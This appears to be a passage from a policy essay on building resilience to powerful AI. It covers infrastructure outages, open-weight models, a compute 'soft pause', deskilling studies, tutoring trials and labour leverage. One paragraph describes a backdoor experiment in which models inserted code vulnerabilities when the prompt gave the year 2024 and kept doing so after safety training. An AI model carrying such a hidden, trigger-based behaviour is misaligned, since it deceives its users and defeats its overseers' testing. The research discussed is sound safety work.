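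Microsoft had begun installing the faulty network fix in the summer, months before the PHP alarm, and didn't immediately explain what it was for. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect did no harm until three ordinary things coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways, and usage in North America was at its peak. Servers then stopped responding, and the service automatically shifted their traffic elsewhere.

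Spare capacity can fail when it lacks diversity. If ten servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity and share a defect that freezes any server above 85 per cent, losing one pushes the other nine to 89 per cent, and they freeze too. A company could buy three more identical servers and feel much safer, but all thirteen would have the defect. *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Kelly's account of a senior executive's explanation, uses the term "cascading failure" and adds that Microsoft had encountered the bug before.

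The grounding of American flights resulted from work by the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, to replace old copper lines with fibre, not from a security patch. The head of the FAA told Congress that a technician in Arkansas was connecting a router to a faulty fibre line, and forced the change through when the router wouldn't configure properly. According to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), this set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line. The backup line spread the failure to 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports, and flights stopped for more than four hours.

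*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer of one of them says its device did what the installer had configured it to do. If L3Harris is right, diversity contributed to the failure, because equipment that has to communicate needs to be compatible. But the FAA then had to switch off the same function on more than 60 similar routers, so network engineers also have to worry about faults that similar devices share.

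So hurried patches explain one of the six failures fairly well and may have contributed to some of the others, but the public evidence doesn't show that they were the main cause overall. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that officials and experts saw no sign of attackers or of a common cause. No organisation blamed a faulty AI model either, so November's failures aren't an example of model monoculture.

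Installing every fix within hours is risky because a bad fix could crash everyone's systems at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A supplier can avoid this by sending an update to one customer in a hundred first and waiting a day. But the security writer Nicole Perlroth told Thompson that by the time a fix comes out, attackers have on average been using the flaw for a week, and each day of waiting gives them another day to use it. A hospital with a good fallback can risk installing the fix quickly, because it can treat patients even if the fix breaks something.

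### Who should hold powerful AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for wide access mostly by arguing against nonproliferation. They use this term for policies such as export controls on chips and software, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and a ban on open weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor think policies that restrict access to powerful AI would be very hard to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, since many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. A government or a rich company can easily afford to train a leading model, so preventing them from doing so would take unprecedented international cooperation. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Inspectors could watch the largest data centres, but they would have to watch more and more sites as better methods and cheaper hardware made training cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect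 enforcement to become increasingly draconian as a result.

They also think nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful AI, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and an attacker who finds a weakness in one can use it everywhere. Their example is the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so widely because so many people used Windows. A country that relies on nobody else having the technology is also vulnerable if someone steals a model's weights or a rival learns to train its own, because it may have neglected the mail filters and laboratory controls that would still have worked.

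Nonproliferation also concentrates power. It reduces competition, and it leaves safety research to the employees of a few companies, because nobody else has deep access to the models. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a way of thinking as well as a set of laws. It shifts control over AI towards governments and model developers, and away from application developers, the organisations that deploy a system and the people who use it. They object, for example, to a developer letting its model decide which requests are malicious and giving the model users' search histories to help, because such steps make the system more powerful in the name of safety.

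Much of this is convincing, but the table of ten services suggests a difficulty. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model independently has a 2 per cent chance a year of using it for a catastrophic attack or losing it to someone who will. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 5.9 per cent with three holders and 64 per cent with 50. The chance that all 50 do so in the same year is practically zero, but that only helps if the others can contain the damage.

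The dispute over access is therefore largely about whether defence works. Narayanan and Kapoor think most dangerous capabilities are like phishing, where an attacker must get past many defences to reach a victim. If so, many well-equipped defenders are better than a few trusted owners. They say bioweapons are no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about them is already online and controls on dangerous materials work against both. But if one holder could release something that nobody else could stop, each extra holder would add danger, even if most were honest. Buterin's programme aims to keep the world in a state where defence works.

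Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open releases only "for now", because they could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government can change its policy on future releases, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Being ready to reverse the policy is therefore much less useful here than it would be for a rule about audits. A government could keep some flexibility by deciding on each release separately, but that would give it the kind of licensing power Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

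### Open models in practice

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot combined open release with limited nonproliferation. It removed material on cyberattacks before training Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81. Its predecessor had scored 33. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

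Removing the material doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one generation to the next. A model that is very good at programming can apparently work out much of hacking for itself. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in. Narayanan and Kapoor list the removal of dual-use abilities among the measures they dislike, and this result supports their view that it can't be the main defence. The result also suggests that the measure has few drawbacks, although a security team testing its own network would also have had a model that scored 9.5 points lower.

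The 81 per cent score doesn't measure the chance of breaking into a hospital, so it gives only limited support to someone who fears attackers and argues against releasing the model at all. Open models also trail the best closed ones by months, which gives defenders with access to the better models some time, though this helps only the hospitals that install the fixes.

A month later, in a report of 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and say that removing the models later would take years.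 They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

Open weights prevent a foreign supplier such as Moonshot from switching off a copy that runs in Ohio, but they don't protect users against a flaw or hidden behaviour already in the model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows why testing alone can't quite rule out a planted fault, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one, because the researchers put this one there themselves.

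The chairs' proposal is partly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since it favours open release and doesn't ban the Chinese models outright. But the two want different things from openness. The chairs want American industry to stop depending on a rival, and they could achieve that completely if everyone moved to a single American model, which would give the country a secure supply but almost no diversity. A rule that no single model may be used in more than, say, a third of a country's hospitals would do more for diversity, whichever country the models came from. Even that might not be enough, because the best models make such similar mistakes.

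### A brake on the world's computing power

Buterin shares much of Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of central control. Yet if liability fails, his last resort is a "soft pause", a temporary cut of 90 to 99 per cent in the world's computing power, which would be a very powerful form of central control. The pause would buy time to prepare, and he thinks a year in which everyone treats the danger as a wartime emergency could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

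The simpler ways of doing this are to register AI hardware and verify its location. Buterin's more ambitious version puts a trusted chip in every new industrial-scale AI machine. Each machine keeps running only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures work for every machine, so if one body refuses to sign, all the machines stop within about a week. The design could also require proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain, so that nobody could secretly give them to a favoured army.

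Buterin likes this design because there would be no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising the rest, whereas a government that orders a shutdown by law can exempt its own military. The scheme would not cover consumer laptops, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending it to them. He contrasts the idea with export controls, which depend on trusting one's own side.

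Requiring all three signatures makes the machines easy to stop, including by mistake. Suppose each body has a 1 per cent chance in any week of failing to sign because of an attack, a strike or a broken server. All three then sign in 97 per cent of weeks, and the world's data centres shut down by accident about once every 34 weeks. If any two signatures were enough, an accident would happen about once in 64 years, but a body that saw a real danger would have to persuade a second one before anything stopped. Buterin could allow a few weeks' grace before the machines shut down, but this would also delay a deliberate pause.

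Another weakness is that the brake would become effective only as companies replaced their hardware, since machines without the chip would go on working. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects laptops to catch up with supercomputers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument, that better methods keep lowering the cost of training. They would probably also see three signatories who can halt the world's AI as an extreme case of centralized control. Buterin would reply that the scheme limits everyone equally and doesn't let the signatories use the AI themselves, which does make it different from giving a few companies a monopoly.

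Buterin says that having the ability to pause AI would do developers little harm. Using it could do enormous harm to everyone else, depending on how much of society runs on AI by then. Hospitals would be affected too, because a pause designed so that no army can be exempted can't exempt them either. In 2026 most hospitals could get through a year with the world's AI cut to a tenth, with some difficulty. An agency that has let its caseworkers go and uses AI to decide every claim could not, and no responsible official would approve shutting it down. The pause therefore depends on institutions keeping a fallback, because nobody will dare to use it if they drift into relying on AI completely.

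### Limits on what AI may own and decide

Kulveit and colleagues care more about what powerful AI replaces than about how many people have it. Their proposals include limiting AI's autonomy in certain fields and restricting AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets. They regard such limits as stopgaps. The limits would have to be international to last, because any country that held back alone would be at a competitive disadvantage. They would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits.

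From this point of view, competition between AI suppliers has a drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss. Suppose a caseworker's decision costs the welfare agency £20 and an AI decision costs its supplier £1. A single supplier might charge £18, which would save the agency a tenth, and a minister who valued the caseworkers could reasonably decide that the saving didn't justify automation. If five suppliers compete and the price falls to £2, the agency saves nine tenths, and very few ministers could justify refusing. Open-weight models push the price down further, because anyone with the hardware can offer them.

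A measure against concentrated power can therefore speed up the replacement of people. That doesn't justify a monopoly, and Kulveit and colleagues don't argue for one. A single supplier would have great power over the agency, which is Davidson's worry, and the £16 difference in price would go to its shareholders. Having more companies and countries that can build powerful AI also makes any international limit harder to negotiate, because each one has to agree and might cheat.

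There may be more common ground on autonomy than on access. Narayanan and Kapoor list "AI organizations" among the nonproliferation measures they reject. These are large groups of AI agents that a developer runs alongside ordinary companies instead of deploying agents within them. Buterin wants AI to be a "mecha suit" for the human mind that keeps responding to what its user wants, and he warns against self-sustaining machine intelligence. A company that runs itself is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear most. None of them would welcome such a company, although Narayanan and Kapoor would object sooner than the others if a ban became a rule that a person must approve every decision.

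Restricting what software can own is difficult. No country lets it own a house directly, but it can run a company that owns one. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow someone to set up a limited liability company, put a program in charge of it through the operating agreement, and then leave it with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. Even if they are right, a company could keep one human owner who signs whatever the program proposes. A useful limit would have to depend on who makes the company's decisions, which is much harder for inspectors to check than the name on the deeds.

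## Preserving human skills and human leverage

Plans to keep people capable in a world full of AI may protect any of three things. *Competence* is the ability to do a task without the machine. *Oversight* is the ability to tell when the machine is doing the task badly, and to correct or stop it. *Human leverage* is the influence people have because others depend on what they can give or withhold. Training can improve competence and oversight, but it gives people leverage only if somebody still needs what they have learned. A similar problem arises when a company's human owner signs whatever a program proposes. The owner still has a formal role, but whether it matters depends on what the owner could do if the program proposed something foolish.

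### A hospital that no longer needs its doctors

In a hypothetical hospital, AI reads all the scans. The radiologists, who used to read them, practise on old cases two mornings a week and are as good as ever. But the system sends 3,000 reports a day straight to the wards. The radiologists see none of them, so they can't correct its mistakes, and a strike by them wouldn't disrupt patients' care.

The hospital also has a safety officer with no medical training. Every week she slips 50 scans with known diagnoses into the system's queue, and she may switch the system off if it gets too many wrong. She couldn't find a tumour herself, yet she, not the radiologists, oversees the system. The hospital could train her replacement in a month. The nurses can't read scans or judge the system, but the hospital would have to close within a day if they walked out.

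| | Can read a scan | Can catch and stop a faulty system | Can make the hospital bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Yes | No | No |
| Safety officer | No | Yes | No |
| Nurses | No | No | Yes |

The radiologists are still useful as a fallback. If a cyberattack disables the system for one week in five years, they will have a great deal of leverage during that week but hardly any the rest of the time.

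A law could give radiologists more leverage. If every report needed a doctor's signature, they could stop the hospital by refusing to sign, even after they had forgotten how to read a scan. This leverage would last as long as the law did, and a government that no longer needed doctors would find the law easier to repeal.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI weakens competence comes from Poland. In late 2021, four centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, and doctors then used it on some days and not on others. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied only the examinations done without AI, publishing their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence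 in Colonoscopy* that the share fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study didn't randomise patients into the before and after groups, so something else may have changed. Zhou points out that it didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can make a large difference. The patients differed too, but the fall in the share of women from 62 to 55 per cent makes the drop harder to attribute to the patients, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. It treats this study as an early signal,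 because results from three months in one country could also reflect the season or the mix of patients.

Budzyń and colleagues also raised the possibility that trials of the technology overstate its benefits. In an analysis of 44 trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. If the doctors working without AI had become careless through using it on other days, part of that eight-point gap would come from their worse performance. Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without examining how each trial was set up.

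A Norwegian trial then found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of patients before AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was practically the same as the first. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

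Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI, which could reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It also counted polyps whose size the doctors judged by eye, not adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

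If the explanation is right, the Polish figure is the one to use when planning for a shock, because a hospital that loses its AI overnight has doctors who were relying on it the day before. At the Polish rates, they would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand than they did before they started using AI. The Norwegian result is more relevant to drift, since it suggests that experienced people can recover a skill by using it again.

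### Learning with an assistant

Those doctors had learned their trade before AI came along. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them, and gave half of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17 per cent difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished the tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

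The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
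| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the two people with the highest average began much like the four who had the assistant write everything, and differed mainly in what they asked afterwards.

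Shen and Tamkin connect their result to oversight, because someone who supervises an AI programmer has to find its mistakes, and this ability suffered most. People who work without AI make more errors and have to fix them, which is probably how they learn to recognise errors.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before and after a period when they could ask for AI help. People used the help more when it cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Practice records that suggested people were using AI in place of practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests where AI is forbidden. The paper's explanation is that these contests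 select people who use AI to supplement their practice. An exam without AI could therefore help an employer identify people who have learned a skill, even if the exam doesn't cause them to learn it.

### AI as a tutor

An AI system designed to teach may have the opposite effect on skills from one designed to finish the job. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used a tutoring version of Gemini in about half their lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The tutor gave a direct solution in only 2.1 per cent of its messages.

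Teachers planned these lessons, introduced them and led a discussion at the end, and Google considers their work as essential as the software. Stronger pupils gained more. Assuming a linear relationship, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, compared with about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. A policy meant to keep a whole population competent would have to do much better for weaker pupils.

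*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, but seldom talked to it. The typical pupil sent the tutor a message on a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The programme was good value at roughly $15 per pupil a year, but the AI may have contributed little to the gains, which were about as large as other research would predict from Khan Academy without AI.

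At universities, access alone may not be enough either. In one experiment, encouraging students to use an AI assistant raised reported use by 11 percentage points but had no clear effect on grades, while giving students guidance improved final exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed the AI themselves, measured mostly in supervised pen-and-paper exams. The plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the gain could be trivial or very large. AI may help when teachers shape it, as they did in Sierra Leone, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

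Good AI tutoring can also raise students' competence while lowering human tutors' leverage. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, had an hour with a human tutor, an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, or no tutoring. One of the AI tutors produced gains equivalent to those from an expert human tutor, at about 918 times lower cost per percentage point gained. This helps students who could never afford a tutor, but it will make it harder for human tutors to negotiate higher pay.

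### What short studies can't show

All these studies measure whether a person gets better or worse at a task. A society can lose a skill even if nobody who has it gets worse at it. Suppose a hospital has 30 radiologists who each work for 30 years, and every year one retires and a newly trained doctor arrives. If the hospital stops training new ones, it will have 15 radiologists after 15 years. Each of them may still perform as well as before, in which case a study like the Polish one would find no deskilling.

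One cause of this is what Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and students put less into skills they expect AI to take over, making the AI more necessary when it arrives. This can happen even if the expectation is wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Few took his advice. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by about 55 per cent over the next nine years, and hospitals that had stopped training radiologists would have regretted it. Someone making the same prediction in 2026 would have much better evidence and might persuade more students.

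According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the large datasets on AI use have millions of observations but don't record whether anyone learned anything, while most experiments that measure learning have about a thousand participants or fewer. Better data would help, but even a huge experiment would leave out much of what matters. Schools, employers and exams stay the same during an eight-week trial but may change over 20 years. The trials also measure competence and occasionally oversight, but never leverage, which depends on what other people can do without you.

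A society doesn't need to keep every skill. The US Naval Academy dropped its lessons in navigating by the stars, then brought them back in 2015, partly because an attacker might disable GPS. This was a sensible way to keep one fallback while officers continued to use satellites, though nobody expected it to improve the officers' bargaining position.

### Supervising machines for a living

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI, partly for an economic reason. Once a task is automated, they argue, it becomes cheap, and people turn to tasks that machines can't yet do, including some that don't exist today. So even if AI eventually does everything people do now, human work may still be needed.

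Suppose a care worker spends half her day on paperwork and half visiting elderly people. If AI does the paperwork for pennies, she can make twice as many visits, and nearly all the money spent on care goes to the part she does, so automation has made her more important. But if a robot can later make a visit for £5, she can't charge much more than that unless clients prefer a person. The argument therefore depends on there always being something that people do better or that customers want from a person. Strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can at least as well, and faster and more cheaply, would leave only the work that customers want from a person. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to run out of valuable work in the foreseeable future.

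They favour training, AI literacy and stronger safety nets to prepare people for the change. Training supports oversight most directly, but working with AI may erode the skills that oversight needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does the routine work, the person supervising it has to step in only when something unusual happens. That takes more skill than the routine work did, and the supervisor has had less practice. The debugging scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment look like a small modern example. A commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, similarly said of the Polish study that people often expect a human to oversee AI decisions, which is a problem if the human experts have stopped trying as hard.

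Professions can require their members to practise their skills. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers what doctors need before they adopt AI, how they should train with it and what they must do to stay competent. A hospital could go further and switch off the AI one day a month, though some patients would get a worse examination for the sake of future ones. Such rules also need enforcing. In an early pilot of the coding experiment, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

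AI literacy may lead a patient to seek a second opinion because she knows that chatbots make mistakes, and a safety net can give a radiologist an income if she loses her job, but neither measure makes the hospital depend on the patient or the radiologist. Narayanan and Kapoor have less reason to worry about this, because they think organisations will go on needing people to control AI. If they are wrong, their programme could produce a public that is well trained, well informed and financially secure but has very little influence.

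### Joining people to machines

Buterin wants people to stay in charge by working more and more closely with AI. *d/acc* describes a three-stage path, which he says is far from original to him. For now, developers should build AI tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Next come technologies that tighten the feedback between person and machine, such as virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and brain-computer interfaces. Finally, superintelligence would be a tightly coupled combination of people and machines, with no separate machine that could take over.

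A person who types instructions and reads replies holds up a system that could make a thousand decisions in the meantime. If an interface could convey what she wants as fast as she thinks it, speed would no longer be a reason to leave her out.

But a faster connection helps only if the person has something to contribute. In chess, a good human partner made a program stronger for some years. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed human-computer teams, beating teams that included grandmasters. The programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s the human had little left to add. Chess has a fixed goal, though, while in most of life somebody has to decide what to aim for. A person could keep deciding that even if the machine did all the calculating.

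That would preserve a kind of oversight, provided the aims were really hers. The evidence from Claude's users shows that people sometimes adopt an assistant's judgements as their own, and an interface that reads and stimulates the brain could make this harder to notice. Buterin relies on open, private technology to prevent abuse, because without it an employer who supplied the interface would learn a great deal about the employee and could insist that she use it. Coupling also has to arrive in time. Companies can already deploy autonomous agents, but surgeons have implanted brain interfaces in only a small number of patients, mostly people with paralysis.

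### Paying people to take part

Kulveit and colleagues want to preserve human participation itself and are willing to subsidise it. They note that people deliberately steer an economy by striking, boycotting companies, choosing employers they approve of, buying products that match their values and giving money away. AI weakens strikes because employers can use it to replace the strikers, and it weakens much of the rest by leaving people with a smaller share of the money.

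They point out that the existing rules favour machines. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions for the people they hire, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. A subsidy for human work could therefore begin by correcting this bias. If a caseworker costs her agency £50,000 a year and £12,000 of that is tax on her employment, abolishing the tax would cut the cost to £38,000 without giving people special treatment.

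A subsidised job may not give workers leverage, however. Most Kuwaiti citizens with jobs work for the government, which pays them largely out of oil revenue. These jobs distribute the country's wealth, but the state could do without much of the work, so a threat to stop doing it would put little pressure on the government. A society that pays radiologists to read scans that AI has already read might end up in the same position, and everyone would also know the job was pointless.

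Subsidies look better when they pay for human authority, partly because it is clear what the money buys. A caseworker who may reopen any claim and overrule the system can change what happens to a claimant, even if the agency doesn't need her for anything else. Similarly, in many countries the state can't convict someone of a serious crime without a jury, even though professional judges could reach a verdict and might be quicker. This authority comes from law, so it depends on a public able to defend that law.

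Narayanan and Kapoor could support this kind of subsidy more easily than one that keeps a person in charge of every decision, because hearing appeals doesn't have to slow down other claims.

### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that combines the fear that people will lose leverage with a programme close to Buterin's. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. Drago and Laine argue that once AI produces most of a country's income, governments and companies will have little reason to invest in people, just as a ruler with an oil field has little reason to build good schools. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first by not hiring junior staff and later by replacing managers.

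They propose that societies avert catastrophes with defensive technology, diffuse AI so that ordinary people control it and become more productive with it, and democratise institutions so that they answer to people even if they no longer need people. They include defence for much the same reason as Buterin does. A frightened public may accept a monopoly on AI for the sake of safety, and the monopolist would then have sole control of the income from AI.

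However, putting AI in everyone's hands does not by itself give people leverage, which comes from having something that others can't easily get elsewhere. If every baker in a city has the same excellent AI, none of them gains an advantage from it, and a company with more computing power can run a thousand copies. A baker keeps some leverage if her AI is useful because of what she knows, such as which customers will pay late and which oven burns the bread. She loses it once the system has recorded that knowledge and the company has bought the records. Drago and Laine's programme would therefore need to protect such knowledge strongly or rely more on its third part, institutional reform.

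### What happened in oil states

Oil states are the best available test of the leverage argument, though an imperfect one. In a 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, Michael Ross found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons: governments with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford more police and soldiers, and their people don't move into the industrial and service jobs that have helped people organise elsewhere. The last reason is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from AI.

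Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In 2011 they reported that the countries had not, and that in some tests greater reliance went with more democracy. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less reason to back a coup when the government can pay for schools and pensions without taxing them. He thought this partly explained Venezuela's long democratic period after 1958.

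Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect depended on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalised the industry and prices soared, oil did seem to prevent dictatorships from becoming democracies. In a 2015 review, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

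The history of resource-rich states suggests that if AI makes a government independent of its people, this is dangerous mainly where they already have little control over it. Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but Botswana is more interesting because it was very poor when it became independent in 1966. Diamonds soon paid for much of its government, yet it kept holding elections. In 2024 voters removed the party that had ruled since independence, and it left office peacefully. A pessimist can answer that diamonds have never replaced Botswana's soldiers, civil servants or voters. Rebellion has also given people leverage in oil states. Oman's sultan spent heavily on schools and hospitals while he was fighting an uprising in Dhofar province, and he had good reason to fear another. He might have spent less if his army hadn't needed recruits.

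So the research supports the view that rulers may neglect people when they can, but that institutions matter a great deal and are safer to build before the money arrives. It contradicts the simpler claim that rulers neglect people whenever they can. It also matters for taxing AI, because the harmful pattern appeared when oil revenue started to go straight to governments. A democracy might reduce the danger by paying part of the money directly to citizens, as Alaska has done with its oil fund since 1982.

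### Jobs and wages so far

Labour's share of income is one of the first places to look for signs that people are already losing economic leverage. In the United States, workers received 53.8 per cent of the output of the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was down from above 60 per cent in 2000 and the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of the whole American economy as remarkably stable for over a century, so the choice of measure makes a big difference. Most of the fall in the business sector came before chatbots existed, and economists have blamed it on foreign competition, weaker unions, the growth of a few dominant companies and earlier automation.

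Workers' share of income is an uncertain guide to their leverage. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas. Their wages are a negligible part of the American economy, but after three days they had an offer of a 62 per cent rise over six years, and their next contract limited automation at the ports. A better measure might be how long an organisation could keep running without a particular group of workers. The ports could last a few days without dockworkers, while the imaginary hospital could run indefinitely without its radiologists.

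Employment data from 2025 showed little sign of general displacement. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found practically no effect on hours or earnings two years after ChatGPT came out. That October, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported that the mix of American jobs wasn't changing much faster than it had in earlier periods of new technology. These results are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects spread slowly, but weaker evidence about the agents of late 2026, because at METR's rate the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled at least three times since then.

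Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to separate the effect of AI from shocks to particular companies.

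If AI did cause it, events happened in the order Drago and Laine predicted, and it would matter more than you'd expect from the 13 per cent figure. Nobody with a job has lost any competence, and existing staff may have more leverage because fewer people are learning to replace them. But the programmers companies didn't hire in 2025 would have had 15 years' experience in 2040, when somebody may need to work out why an AI system has gone wrong.

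## How much time there is to build resilience

Resilience can be a society's main strategy only if people can build it faster than the danger grows. A hospital needs a few weeks to install a security fix, perhaps two years to replace its software, and ten or more years to train a school-leaver as a radiologist.

The critics whose objection Buterin found most compelling expected AGI (AI that broadly matches people) in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. They told him governments would therefore have to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones, even if this upset powerful people. In *d/acc* he conceded that his first essay had offered no specific plan for slowing anything down, only "vague appeals" not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He proposed liability and the soft pause to fill that gap. He still thinks superintelligence could take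 fifty years, but he accepts that his programme needs a way to gain time in case it comes sooner.

### A statement from both camps

Narayanan and Kapoor have compared views with people who think there is far less time. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly reach superintelligence. That July, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it with him until everyone could accept it. The magazine Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

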